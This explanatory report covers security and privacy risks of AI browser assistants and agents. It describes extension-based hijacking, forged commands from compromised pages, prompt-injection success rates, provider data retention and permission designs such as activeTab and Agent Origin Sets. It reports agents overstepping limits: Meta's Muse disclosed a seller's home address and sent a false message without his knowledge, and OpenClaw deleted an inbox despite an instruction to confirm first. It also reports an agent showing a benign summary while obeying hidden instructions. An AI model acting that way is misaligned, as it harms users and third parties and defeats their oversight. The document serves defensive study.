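A browser extension can also take over the trusted page. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (September 2026) reported on BragJack, a set of demonstrations by the company Forever Security in which a single malicious extension could command the AI features of five products. The extension needed two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use to change web pages. The table shows what it could do in each product.

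| Product | Read local files | Control the agent | Take screenshots | Use camera and microphone | Read browsing history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Opera Neon | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude in Chrome | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The differences follow from what each vendor allowed its assistant to do. The researchers judged that Comet fared worst because Perplexity had given its agent the broadest powers. An attacker's control of an agent is serious even where the other columns are marked "no". Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, lists among the outcomes an agent that summarised the user's emails and sent the summary out.

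Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated its severity at 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw, which was rated 4.2, in July. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude are not in the public register of vulnerabilities and rely on Forever Security's own account, although all five vendors paid the company rewards for its reports.

Installing a malicious extension is dangerous even without an assistant, because an extension with permission to change web pages can already read much of what appears on them. In BragJack, the assistant on Chrome also let such an extension open files on the computer and switch on the camera, two things the extension should not be able to do.

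LayerX found a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension. According to CyberScoop, it let any other extension plant instructions for Claude, even one without special permissions. In LayerX's demonstration, Claude found a file in the user's Google Drive and shared it with an outside address. The extension that gave the command had no access to Google Drive and relied entirely on the access the user had granted to Claude.

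Anthropic's repair shows that a permission prompt cannot protect the user if an attacker can turn it off. The company added checks to the mode in which Claude asks for approval, but Arghire reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek that an attacker could switch Claude to the mode that does not ask. According to LayerX, the user was not told about the switch or asked to approve it.

### From the browser to the computer's files

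Desktop assistants extend the same problem to files and programs outside the browser. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a flaw involving Claude Dispatch, a feature that let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. A browser extension that could control Anthropic's website could use Dispatch to run code on the computer where Claude Desktop was installed. That code could reach the same files as Claude Desktop, and Weizman gives source code and cloud credentials as examples of what an employee's machine might hold.

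A malicious extension on one computer could also run code on another computer signed in to the same Claude account. For example, if an employee used a personal Claude account on a work laptop and a home browser, an extension on the home browser could run code on the laptop, even if the employer had checked every extension there and found nothing wrong.

Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that the underlying design remains in Claude Cowork and other features that let a website direct an agent on the user's machine. Connecting only the folders needed limits what an attacker with a stolen command could obtain through Cowork's file access.

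### Commands from a compromised page

Browsers run each website in its own process, a confined part of the program, so that a page that exploits a browser bug to take control of its process still cannot reach other sites. To get further, an attacker normally needs a second bug to escape the process, and such bugs are hard to find. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) shows that an AI agent can remove the need for this second bug.

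Lee and colleagues examined two open-source AI browsers and seven Chrome extensions, one of which, Sider, had six million users. All of them kept the agent in a protected process, separate from the web pages, but the two sides had to exchange messages so the agent could read pages. In most products, the protected side did not check where a message came from. A compromised page could send a message that looked like a request from the user, and the agent would carry it out.

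Forged requests worked on eight of the nine products. The ninth, WebPilot, could only read and summarise pages, so there was no risky action for an attacker to trigger. The researchers could also read data stored by the products, including the key to the user's paid model service in seven of them and past chats in five. In one demonstration, the agent opened a conference submission site where the user was signed in and sent the attacker the abstract of the user's unpublished paper. In another, it sent a deceptive email from the user's Gmail account, using details from the user's earlier chats.

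For these tests, the researchers used an older version of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, with known bugs. A user with an up-to-date browser would be safe from those bugs. But Lee and colleagues note that between 2023 and 2025, Chrome had on average at least one new bug every two months that would let a page take over its own process. Trail of Bits adds that many AI browsers run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security updates.

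### Why better resistance to injection would not stop these attacks

Lee and colleagues describe the agents they tested as confused deputies, like the compiler in Hardy's story. A well-trained model has a chance of recognising that a hostile hotel review is not from the user, because the review arrives as part of a page. But a forged request arrives as the user's own words, so a model that obeys its user perfectly would carry it out.

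Some commands never reach the model, so it has no chance to refuse them, as when Varonis called Copilot's tools directly. Training might still help when a forged request is plainly harmful, since models refuse some requests from their own users. But "read my latest email" and "send this message" are normal requests, and an assistant that refused them would be useless.

Forged commands can also do more than injected text. Lee and colleagues consider it unlikely that an injection in a web page could carry an agent through tasks as long as theirs, because the agent would have to keep following a stranger's text through many steps. An agent that receives a forged command treats it as the user's own request. To stop forged commands, they propose checking where each command came from, which the browser can do reliably because it keeps its own record of which process belongs to which site. This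 check would not have protected the user who asked Comet for a summary, because that request was genuine.

### How often injections succeed

Vendors report considerable progress against attacks through text. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. It compared the model alone, the model with the original safeguards and the model with improved ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives the resulting attack success rate as 1% and describes it as still a meaningful risk.

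Later models did better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. Anthropic says Opus 5's resistance improved most in coding, computer use and browser use. The company has since released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

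Zero failures in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. If the scenarios were independent trials, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still pass all 129 about one time in twenty. The scenarios also cover only attacks the testers thought of, and a real attacker will look for others, as LayerX and Trail of Bits did.

An attack's chance of success depends on the task as well as the model. VentureBeat compared results from the February 2026 safety report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface of windows and buttons and reasoned at length before acting, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.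 A single success rate for a model is therefore of little use in judging a particular user's risk unless it is reported with the task, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

### What happens over many attempts

A low rate for one attempt can become a high one over many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

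1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the next. Real attempts often are not. Suppose that 1% of the combinations of task and hostile text always fool a certain assistant and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is again 1%, but an attacker who repeats the same text on the same task 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. If attempts against Opus 4.6 had been independent, with a 17.8% chance of success each, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would have reached about 98% by the twentieth attempt. The measured figure was 78.6% after 200, so some test cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

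Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure and changes the text may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Anthropic's automated attacker tried many techniques, so its 1% success rate should not be read as the chance that a single hostile page succeeds.

If an attacker's hostile comment reaches 10,000 assistants and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect about 100 successes. Whether the attempts are independent affects how far the actual number might stray from 100, but not the average. A success rate that one user might accept can still be worthwhile for an attacker who can post the same comment on a popular page.

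### The case for layered defences

Vendors do not promise to stop every prompt injection. Nolan (December 2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI expected some attacks on AI browsers to always remain possible. Vendors argue that several imperfect defences together can make the remaining risk small enough to accept, much as people use email despite fraud.

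That month, OpenAI found a new class of injection attacks on Atlas through its own testing. It responded with a model trained against such attacks and stronger safeguards in the surrounding software, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). Anthropic adds classifiers, separate programs that look for suspicious content, and hires specialists to attack its products. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart, and also runs detection tools. The vendors also try to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

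Combining the two defences can work. Suppose the model obeys 2% of hostile texts and a classifier misses 10% of them. If the two fail independently, only 0.2% of the texts get past both. But an attacker who knows about both defences will write a text designed to evade both, which makes the real figure higher. In the hardest test of Opus 4.6, the safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts by only about a quarter.

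Whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on what the assistant can reach. If it can read only two public hotel pages, a successful injection gives the user a bad recommendation. If it can read a mailbox, the user could lose every account that sends its sign-in codes there, as the Comet case showed. The vendors' success rates are the same in both situations, so the argument for layered defences is much stronger for a narrow grant than for a broad one. It is weakest against forged commands, because a defence that looks for hostile text on web pages can't detect them.

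### Demonstrations and confirmed harm

Researchers carried out the thefts described above to show what was possible. The Hacker News states that nobody had seen the BragJack attacks used against real users. Such demonstrations reveal how a product behaves under certain conditions, but they don't measure how many people have lost data. Several also began with a step that a real attacker would find difficult, such as breaking into a vendor's website or getting a malicious extension installed.

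But the absence of known victims is only weak evidence of safety, because this kind of theft is hard to notice. To the mail service or bank, it looks like an ordinary visit by a signed-in customer. Varonis warns that the signs may appear only later and elsewhere, as unusual access to files or unexpected outgoing connections. The user may notice nothing odd either. In one of Trail of Bits' tests, the assistant displayed a harmless summary of a document about butterflies while following the instructions the document really contained.

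## What can go wrong when nobody attacks?

Even when no page is malicious, an assistant can put private information where its user does not want it. Suppose a user asks for a hotel comparison and grants access to all twelve open tabs, one of which is a health portal. The assistant may compare the hotels well, but a test result from the portal may still end up in its memory or in a saved chat on the provider's servers. An agent may also pass such information on to someone else while carrying out a request.

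### What the provider keeps

Once the text of a page enters the model's context, it becomes part of the chat. OpenAI says that when its Chrome extension is used, it stores whatever enters the context, such as text the agent reads from a page, screenshots and summaries. It keeps no separate, complete record of what the extension does in the browser. If the user lets the agent consult the browsing history, the relevant entries also enter the context, and these can include search terms, internal company addresses and activity from the user's other signed-in devices.

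Text the assistant reads from a bank's page falls under the same rules as a question the user typed. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company uses conversations on personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off. By default, it does not use conversations on business and education accounts. However, if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a response, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training. A user who rates a hotel comparison could therefore let OpenAI train on the text of every tab the assistant read for it.

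OpenAI's retired Atlas browser had one training switch for browsing and another for chats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* describes the browsing switch as off by default. But OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* explained that a user who allowed training on ChatGPT chats also allowed it for chats in Atlas, and that page content attached to a chat followed that setting. So if browsing training was off and chat training was on, asking a question about a page could make its content available for training, even though just reading it would not.

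Deleting a chat may not delete what the assistant learned from it. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance that users who want ChatGPT to forget something must delete every source where it appears (past and archived chats, files and the memory summary) and disconnect any app that holds it. Atlas kept its own browser memories, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns former users not to assume that uninstalling the browser deletes them.

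Revoking access does not affect content the assistant has already read. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, quotes Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, who says that an agent with access to a credit card account can read all the past transactions within a second and that there is "no taking back" such data. The table uses OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT to show how little each of the usual precautions covers by itself.

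| What the user does | What this stops or removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off model training | Training on the account's chats, with some exceptions | The saved chats |
| Deletes a chat | The transcript | Memories made from it |
| Deletes and turns off memory | The remembered information in the summary | Past chats, which can supply new memories if the user turns memory on again |
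| Uses a temporary chat | Chat history, new memories and training | A copy for up to 30 days, for safety purposes |
| Disconnects an account | Further reading | Whatever the assistant has already read |

### What browser assistants have sent

Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, recorded network traffic to check what left the browser when they used ten popular assistants that came as browser extensions. (The conference version covers nine.) They visited 20 websites, including a news site, a Gmail account and a university health portal, and on each one they asked the assistant to summarise the page and then asked a follow-up question.

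All but one of the extensions generated their answers on outside servers, so the page content had to leave the user's computer. Harpa collected the complete structure of the page on all 20 sites, although it was listed in Chrome's extension store as not collecting user data. Merlin also collected what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number entered on the IRS refund page. On the health portal, some assistants collected enough to answer questions about the patient's entire medical history.

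Merlin also sent the user's questions to Google Analytics, a service that website owners use to measure traffic. The table in the first section lists the provider as the usual destination, but in cases like this the content also goes elsewhere.

Two of the products handled private pages with more care. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address to the company's servers, which fetched the page without the user's cookies and so never received the private version. Wiseone asked for consent on every new website.

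The audit dates from early 2025, and the products have changed since, but they haven't always moved to collecting less data. Perplexity went on to release the Comet browser, which does read signed-in pages, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a year later.

### Trackers on the chatbots' own websites

Providers can also pass on parts of a chat through the advertising and analytics tools built into their websites. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded the traffic. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company. Three of them (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a session replay service that records what appears on a page so that the site's owner can see how visitors use it. Fifteen chatbots shared the chat's web address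 or an identifier. An identifier lets the recipient link pieces of information to the same conversation, though it doesn't reveal what the user wrote.

Tracking scripts on ordinary websites routinely collect the page's title, such as a news headline. After the first question, many chatbots change the page's title to a summary of what the user asked, so trackers can collect that too. A test with a single question can miss leaks that begin later, so Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, sent more than one question and switched back and forth between chats. Of the 42 platforms they tested in May 2026, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. Thirteen of the general-purpose chatbots leaked titles or prompts, and 11 of those also gave trackers the user's email address.

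Neither study tested an assistant that reads open tabs. The results could still apply to one that saves its chats to the user's ordinary chatbot account, because a chat title about a clinic's letter would appear on the provider's website when the user reopened the chat there. Private chats did much better. In the seven chatbots that offered them, Jazlan and colleagues saw no content or identity reach an outside company.

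### How material from one task turns up in another

People share information expecting it to stay in a certain setting. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not an employer. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to web agents.

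An assistant that remembers what it has read can break such norms without sending anything to a new company. Roesner and Kohlbrenner saw Comet recall details from earlier pages in a later chat. Two of the extensions that Vekaria and colleagues audited carried the user's questions over from one page to another, while eight kept them separate. The researchers also let each assistant see hints about a user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests, and later asked it questions to test whether it had kept them. After the search tests, four of the assistants gave answers showing that they had profiled the user on all five traits.

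Until mid-2026, ChatGPT's memory was mainly a list of stored facts. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) describes its replacement, which combines information from many conversations and updates it over time. The resulting profile can include things the user never typed, and Caswell's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (2026) reports that users cannot see all of it. Users could delete an entry about a clinic from the old list, but it is harder to correct a conclusion they cannot see.

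In the twelve-tab example, the assistant might read about a medical appointment in the health portal and later recommend a hotel because it is near the clinic. That could be thoughtful if the user is alone, but very awkward if a colleague is looking at the same screen. The assistant can make this mistake because it has the information about the appointment without the expectations about who should see it.

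An assistant can also combine scattered details to reveal something that none of them reveals alone. *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that in an early test, Meta's personal agent, Muse, worked out where a user's family lived from a shipping address in a connected Amazon account. The user probably hadn't thought of the account as a record of relatives' addresses.

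ChatGPT creates no memories from temporary chats, but a personalised temporary chat can still draw on existing memories. To prevent this, the user has to turn personalisation off at the start of the chat.

### When the agent tells a website too much

Overreach means reading or doing something the user's task did not call for, whether or not the assistant had technical permission. An agent on a shopping site can overreach by revealing more about its user than the purchase requires. Roh and colleagues measured this on Amazon and eBay with no attacker involved. They gave agents shopping requests along with emails, chat histories or other background, and marked in advance which personal details each task required.

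In one of their examples, a user wants affordable glucose test strips from Amazon. The background shows that the user has type 2 diabetes, is divorced and has $1,000 a month. The researchers count the diabetes as relevant, and the divorce and the income as irrelevant. An agent can give away the divorce in four ways:

| | Stated outright | Left for the site to infer |
|---|---|---|
| In typed text | Searching for test strips for recently divorced women | Searching for glucose products for a single mother |
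| In clicks and scrolling | Choosing a filter labelled "Recently Divorced" | Browsing a section of party supplies for single mothers |

Across 1,080 runs, the agents disclosed irrelevant details about five times as often through clicks and scrolling as through typed text. On Amazon alone, gpt-4o openly disclosed such details 1,151 times through clicks and other navigation. A filter that checks only what an agent types would have missed most of these disclosures.

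The classification of income is debatable, since a budget helps an agent decide what is affordable. But the agent can use the figure to choose a product without revealing it to the shop, and the researchers were counting disclosures. The numbers need more caution, because the researchers deliberately included private details in the background texts, used another language model to judge what a website could infer, and ran the agents on OpenAI models (gpt-4o, o3 and o4-mini) that are now several generations old. Newer models may overshare less. Researchers still treat the problem as unresolved. *AgentTell* (2026), published in September, is a benchmark for whether a browser agent's behaviour reveals a secret about its user, such as the identity of a health provider.

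### A home address and an inbox

In late September 2026, a Toronto content creator named Matt Robb listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse handle the sale as an experiment. Sataua reports that within a day a buyer was standing outside Robb's house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup, given out his home address and, when the buyer arrived, written "Yep, I'm here!" from his account.

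An address is relevant to a pickup, so a rule against sharing irrelevant details would not have prevented this. To prevent it, Robb would have needed a say in who received the address and when. The false message was a separate mistake, since Muse had no way to be at the door.

Meta designed Muse to ask before it sends an email or spends money, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users could limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Executives also worried that people asked to approve every small step would start approving without thinking, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and carries out authorised, lower-risk ones without asking. A Marketplace message is neither an email nor a payment, which may be why this one went out without a question.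 But a message can be harmless or serious depending on its content and recipient. An agent needs no approval to ask whether a keyboard is still available, but it does need approval to send a home address to a stranger.

Axios also mentions Summer Yue, who works at Meta. She had given access to her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In a post on X in February 2026, Yue described how the agent began deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm first. She had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. The agent was technically able to delete messages, and her instruction was the only safeguard.

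### Why an instruction in the chat is not an enforced limit

Yue had taken a natural precaution by telling the agent something like "Ask me before you delete anything." That instruction is added to the context as text, next to the emails and the agent's own notes. It makes the model more likely to ask first, and with a good model it will usually work. But no separate program checks each action against the instruction and blocks those that conflict with it.

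The instruction to ask before deleting can therefore fail even when the model tries to follow it. The model may not treat merging two folders as deleting, or may treat an earlier "yes" as approval for the whole batch. During a long task, the model's limited context can also fill up, and the surrounding software may then drop older material or replace it with a summary. That summary may keep the goal of tidying the inbox but leave out the instruction to ask first.

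Roh and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt did not stop agents from oversharing, and in some cases the agents overshared more. Removing the irrelevant details before the task began left the agents with none to reveal.

An enforced limit works outside the model. If a user connects a mail account with a read-only token, the mail service rejects any request to delete, whatever led the model to make it. A setting in the assistant's own menus may not be enforced this way. As Claude's unapproved email drafts showed, an "ask first" setting protects the user only if software checks it for every way the assistant can perform the action.

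### Other people's data

Much of what a user can open is about other people, such as an inbox full of their messages, a teacher's grade book or a doctor's patient list. The user can click "allow", but these people do not get a prompt and usually never learn that there was one. Vekaria and colleagues found that assistants collected whole email threads along with the addresses in them, so one participant's choice of extension exposed everybody in the conversation.

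The buyer in Robb's case was also such a third party, and travelled to a stranger's house at night for a pickup the seller knew nothing about.

According to OpenAI's *Consumer privacy*, the company tries to remove personal identifiers from its training data and trains its models to decline requests for private information about real people, such as addresses. These safeguards make ChatGPT less likely to reveal details about a user's correspondent to other users. But they do not remove the correspondent's email from the chat where the assistant read it, and the correspondent cannot delete that chat or opt it out of training.

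The principle of data minimisation in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fits this problem well. It requires organisations to keep personal data "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. The GDPR also gives special protection to certain categories of data, including health data, and several of the secrets in *AgentTell* fall into these categories. An individual who sorts private mail at home is generally exempt, but the exemption does not cover the company that supplies the tool.

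The more broadly a provider defines its purpose, the less the minimisation rule requires. If the purpose is to compare hotels in two of twelve open tabs, the provider can hardly justify collecting the other ten. It could answer that the user asked for a general assistant that knows what is on the screen, and that this requires all twelve. That broader purpose is harder to defend when the tabs contain data about other people, because they did not ask for an assistant.

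American rules depend more on who holds the data. Vekaria and colleagues call collecting medical records without proper consent a clear violation of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. That claim is doubtful when the patient installed the extension, since HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and the firms working for them. It would be much more serious if a clinic's employee opened a patient's record with the same extension running.

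### What wide access is good for

People grant broad access because it is useful. Veronica Rivera, a security and privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that agents are "unprecedentedly useful" and compared using one to handing over "your keys and a to-do list". Both the help and the risk depend on what access the user grants. Without access to the open tabs, TechRadar's reviewer would have had to copy the details for the Saturday plan into the chat. Memory also saves the user from having to explain a food allergy before every trip.

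More context does not always produce better work, however. When Roh and colleagues removed details a task did not need, the agents' success rate rose by up to 17.9%. In those tests, the irrelevant material hindered the agents as well as leaking, so removing it improved both privacy and usefulness.

The researchers knew beforehand what was relevant, but a user often does not. The two hotel pages are enough to compare prices, but the calendar has the dates, and the mailbox may hold a message from the airline, which has moved the flight to the next morning. A user who has forgotten that message will not think to share it, and an assistant limited to the two tabs will recommend a room for the wrong night. To find the message, the assistant would have to search the mailbox, which also contains the clinic's letters.

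## How can design limit what the assistant is able to read?

In the hotel example, the airline's message and the clinic's letters are in the same mailbox, but the user can open the message and share only that. The letters never reach the model, so neither a hostile page nor a mistake by the model can reveal them. Designers can limit access this way before the assistant reads anything, by item, website, browser profile or account permission. These limits usually mean extra clicks or a task that the assistant can no longer finish.

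### Access that follows from the user's own act

When someone attaches a photo to an email, they pick it from a list of files on the computer. The operating system can treat that choice as the permission, giving the mail program the photo but no access to the rest of the folder. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea from files to cameras, location, contacts and content held in other applications.

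The researchers objected to the two usual ways of granting permission at the time. Android apps listed their permissions at installation, before the user had any task in mind, and then kept them permanently. Apple's iOS interrupted the user with a prompt when an app first requested access. In the researchers' design, a click the user makes anyway, such as pressing a camera button, also grants the permission.

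A malicious app could try to trick the user into clicking the button that grants access, so a trusted part of the operating system draws the button and the app only sets aside space for it. The app can't change or cover the button. The system activates it only after the whole button has stayed visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, which stops an app from moving it under a finger that is about to tap something else. If the user grants access for one use, the system transfers the single item itself, so the app can't save the permission for later.

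To see how often apps need more than this, Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps in 2011 and found 143 uses of resources such as the camera and the contact list. In 62% of these uses, the app needed access only once or for one session, directly after something the user did. Of the 100 apps, 91 needed no other kind of access. The researchers also reviewed known security flaws in Chrome and Firefox that involved access to the user's devices and data. They judged that the design would have prevented 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox.

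The idea suits an assistant that reads one page at a time. In Firefox's AI mode, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe it, page text reaches the model only when the user clicks the "Summarize page" button. Attaching a tab in Brave, Gemini or Claude is similar. But an agent that operates the browser can also click, which was not a concern in 2012. If it could press the "add tab" button, a click would no longer show that the user wanted to share the tab. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend putting certain sensitive actions in a protected part of the interface that only a real user can operate.

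Chrome offers extension developers a permission called activeTab, which limits an extension to the tab where the user invokes it. According to Google's developer documentation, the extension gains access when the user, for instance, clicks its icon or presses its keyboard shortcut. It keeps that access while the user moves between pages of the same site, and loses it when the user goes to another site or closes the tab. An attacker who takes over the extension therefore has to wait for the user to invoke it and then gets access to only one tab, rather than to every page at once, as they would if the extension had access to all sites.

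Chrome itself enforces the activeTab limit, whereas the site-by-site permissions of the ChatGPT and Claude extensions depend on the vendor's own software. According to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, the browser never stores an activeTab grant, so the user doesn't have to remember to revoke it. By contrast, an extension that gives up an ordinary optional permission can take it back later without a new prompt.

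activeTab narrows the content and the duration, but not the operations. While the access lasts, an extension that also holds Chrome's scripting permission can run code in the page, so it can change what it reads. The design is also impractical for an agent. To compare two hotels, the user would have to invoke the extension on each page, and the extension couldn't use activeTab to read a third hotel's page that it had opened without the user.

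### Lists of sites and separate profiles

A blocklist takes the user much less effort than choosing every page, especially if the vendor writes it, but it doesn't protect sensitive sites that the vendor leaves out. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide for Claude in Chrome lists the categories Claude may block by default: financial services, banking, investment platforms, cryptocurrency exchanges, adult content and pirated content. The list does not include health portals or webmail. Anthropic's tutorial describes a complete block on financial sites, whereas its safety guide describes a permission prompt.

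Google's list covers more subjects but restricts access to them less. Parker (2025) writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that Chrome's agent needs the user's confirmation before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or personal medical information. Chrome compares the address with a fixed list, so text on a hostile page can't influence the check. The agent can still reach a sensitive site if the user confirms without thinking.

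Employers can impose an allowlist, which blocks any site not on it, including ones nobody thought of. An allowlist still gives access to whole sites, though, so an employee who needs help with one email exposes the inbox. Anthropic warns that Claude's screenshots capture whatever is visible in the tabs it works in and that Claude can't filter out the sensitive parts. Employers can also give the agent the same access limits as the employee. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google post about Chrome for businesses, explains that an agent can't open data that the employee isn't authorised to see. This protects the employer's other secrets, but least privilege requires limiting the agent to less than the employee can read, which this control doesn't do.

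A separate browser profile keeps the assistant from reading private pages. Each profile has its own cookies, so a new one is not signed in to the user's bank or clinic. Anthropic recommends using Claude in a profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. The websites enforce this limit by requiring a login, so it holds even if the model follows every hostile instruction it reads. In Trail of Bits' tests, agents could fetch private pages that were not open in any tab, and a separate profile protects those pages too.

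In a clean profile, the assistant can't help with anything behind a login until the user signs in. Google's auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out web tasks, can run in a remote browser, and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that a task there stops when a website requires sign-in, until the user takes over. Each time a user signs in to finish a task, the clean profile becomes more like the ordinary one. Saved chats and memories may also be available in both profiles if the user has the same assistant account in each.

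### Google's Agent Origin Sets

Fixed lists don't change with the task, although an assistant needs a bank's site to answer a question about a bank charge and doesn't need it to compare hotels. Parker describes Agent Origin Sets, a limit that changes with the request. In the full design, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each session. Gemini may read content from origins on the read-only list, and it may also click and type on those on the read-writable list. Chrome can withhold everything else from the model, including embedded frames, so an advertisement inside a hotel page would not reach it.

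The planning model proposes origins, and a separate gating function decides which are relevant. Google keeps web content away from the gating function so that a hostile page can't influence it directly. The planning model may also use pages the user has explicitly shared, but it can't add a new origin by itself.

Parker writes that Google's first version was simpler and tracked only the read-writable list. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Gemini early the next year, it still read frames from other origins, but they tested it on pages where the user had opened the assistant, and different rules may apply there. In a post of August 2026, Berschadski describes the agent as confined to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" but doesn't mention a separate read-only list.

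Deciding what is relevant is the hard part. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Google's system does this, or how well the decision withstands malicious input. A planner manipulated by a hostile page can't pass that page to the gating function, but it can propose access to the user's webmail. That might look sensible for a hotel comparison, since people keep booking confirmations there. A strict gating function would refuse, so the assistant would miss the airline's message, while a lenient one would let it read the clinic's letters as well. Parker expects to tune the system to reduce friction, but gives no figures for how often it makes either mistake.

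The user or the website, rather than a model, could decide what the assistant reads. Users can choose which tabs to share, but this takes them more work. Websites could also set the rules, as in ceLLMate, a research system that applies policies supplied by each site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that this depends on the policies being correct and adds to web developers' work. A clinic that knows which of its pages are sensitive also can't tell when a patient wants help with one.

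### Narrower permissions for connected accounts

A read-only OAuth token keeps the assistant from changing a connected account, and the mail or calendar service enforces that limit. The token does little for privacy, though, because permission to read mail usually covers the whole mailbox.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistake or theft can do harm. For agents that businesses run on its cloud service, AWS, Amazon describes credentials that cover one task and expire after 15 to 60 minutes. Microsoft advises companies to give an agent a minimal role, add permissions only while a workflow needs them, and have the system remove them automatically at the end. It warns that permissions otherwise grow unnoticed. For example, a team might give an agent broad reading rights because the job looks harmless, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and add more permissions than that requires.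 Microsoft also warns against judging each connection separately, because an agent with access to email, files and a code repository can combine what it finds in ways that nobody approved.

A system can check every request correctly and still leave access in place long after the task is over. *CreepScope* (2026) treats these as separate properties, one concerning each use of a permission and the other its whole lifetime. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found a problem of the second kind in Claude Cowork, which it tested in May and June 2026. New sessions started without the folder permissions from earlier ones, but an old session kept its permissions and could use them again when the user reopened it. The paper found no way to revoke them permanently except through operating-system settings or by uninstalling the app.

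OAuth permissions, called scopes, cover kinds of operation, such as reading mail, rather than the particular items a task concerns. Shorter-lived or read-only tokens don't remove this limitation. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that dividing scopes more finely can't fix it either, because the items depend on the user's request. It proposes PAuth, which derives a permission from the wording of the task. For the airline's message, that could mean permission to read mail from one sender. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, and on a separate installation of the OpenClaw agent, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises doubts about the approach because a request in ordinary language can be ambiguous, and a manipulated one may cover more than the user intended.

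### MiniScope and the smallest sufficient permission

Even within OAuth, services offer many overlapping scopes, and picking the smallest sufficient set by hand is difficult. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built MiniScope, a system that computes this set. It sits between the agent and the user's accounts. The agent first submits a plan of its calls, which are individual requests to a service, such as listing messages. MiniScope works out which scopes the plan needs, asks the user to approve any that are missing, and blocks all calls outside the approved scopes. The agent never receives the user's real credentials.

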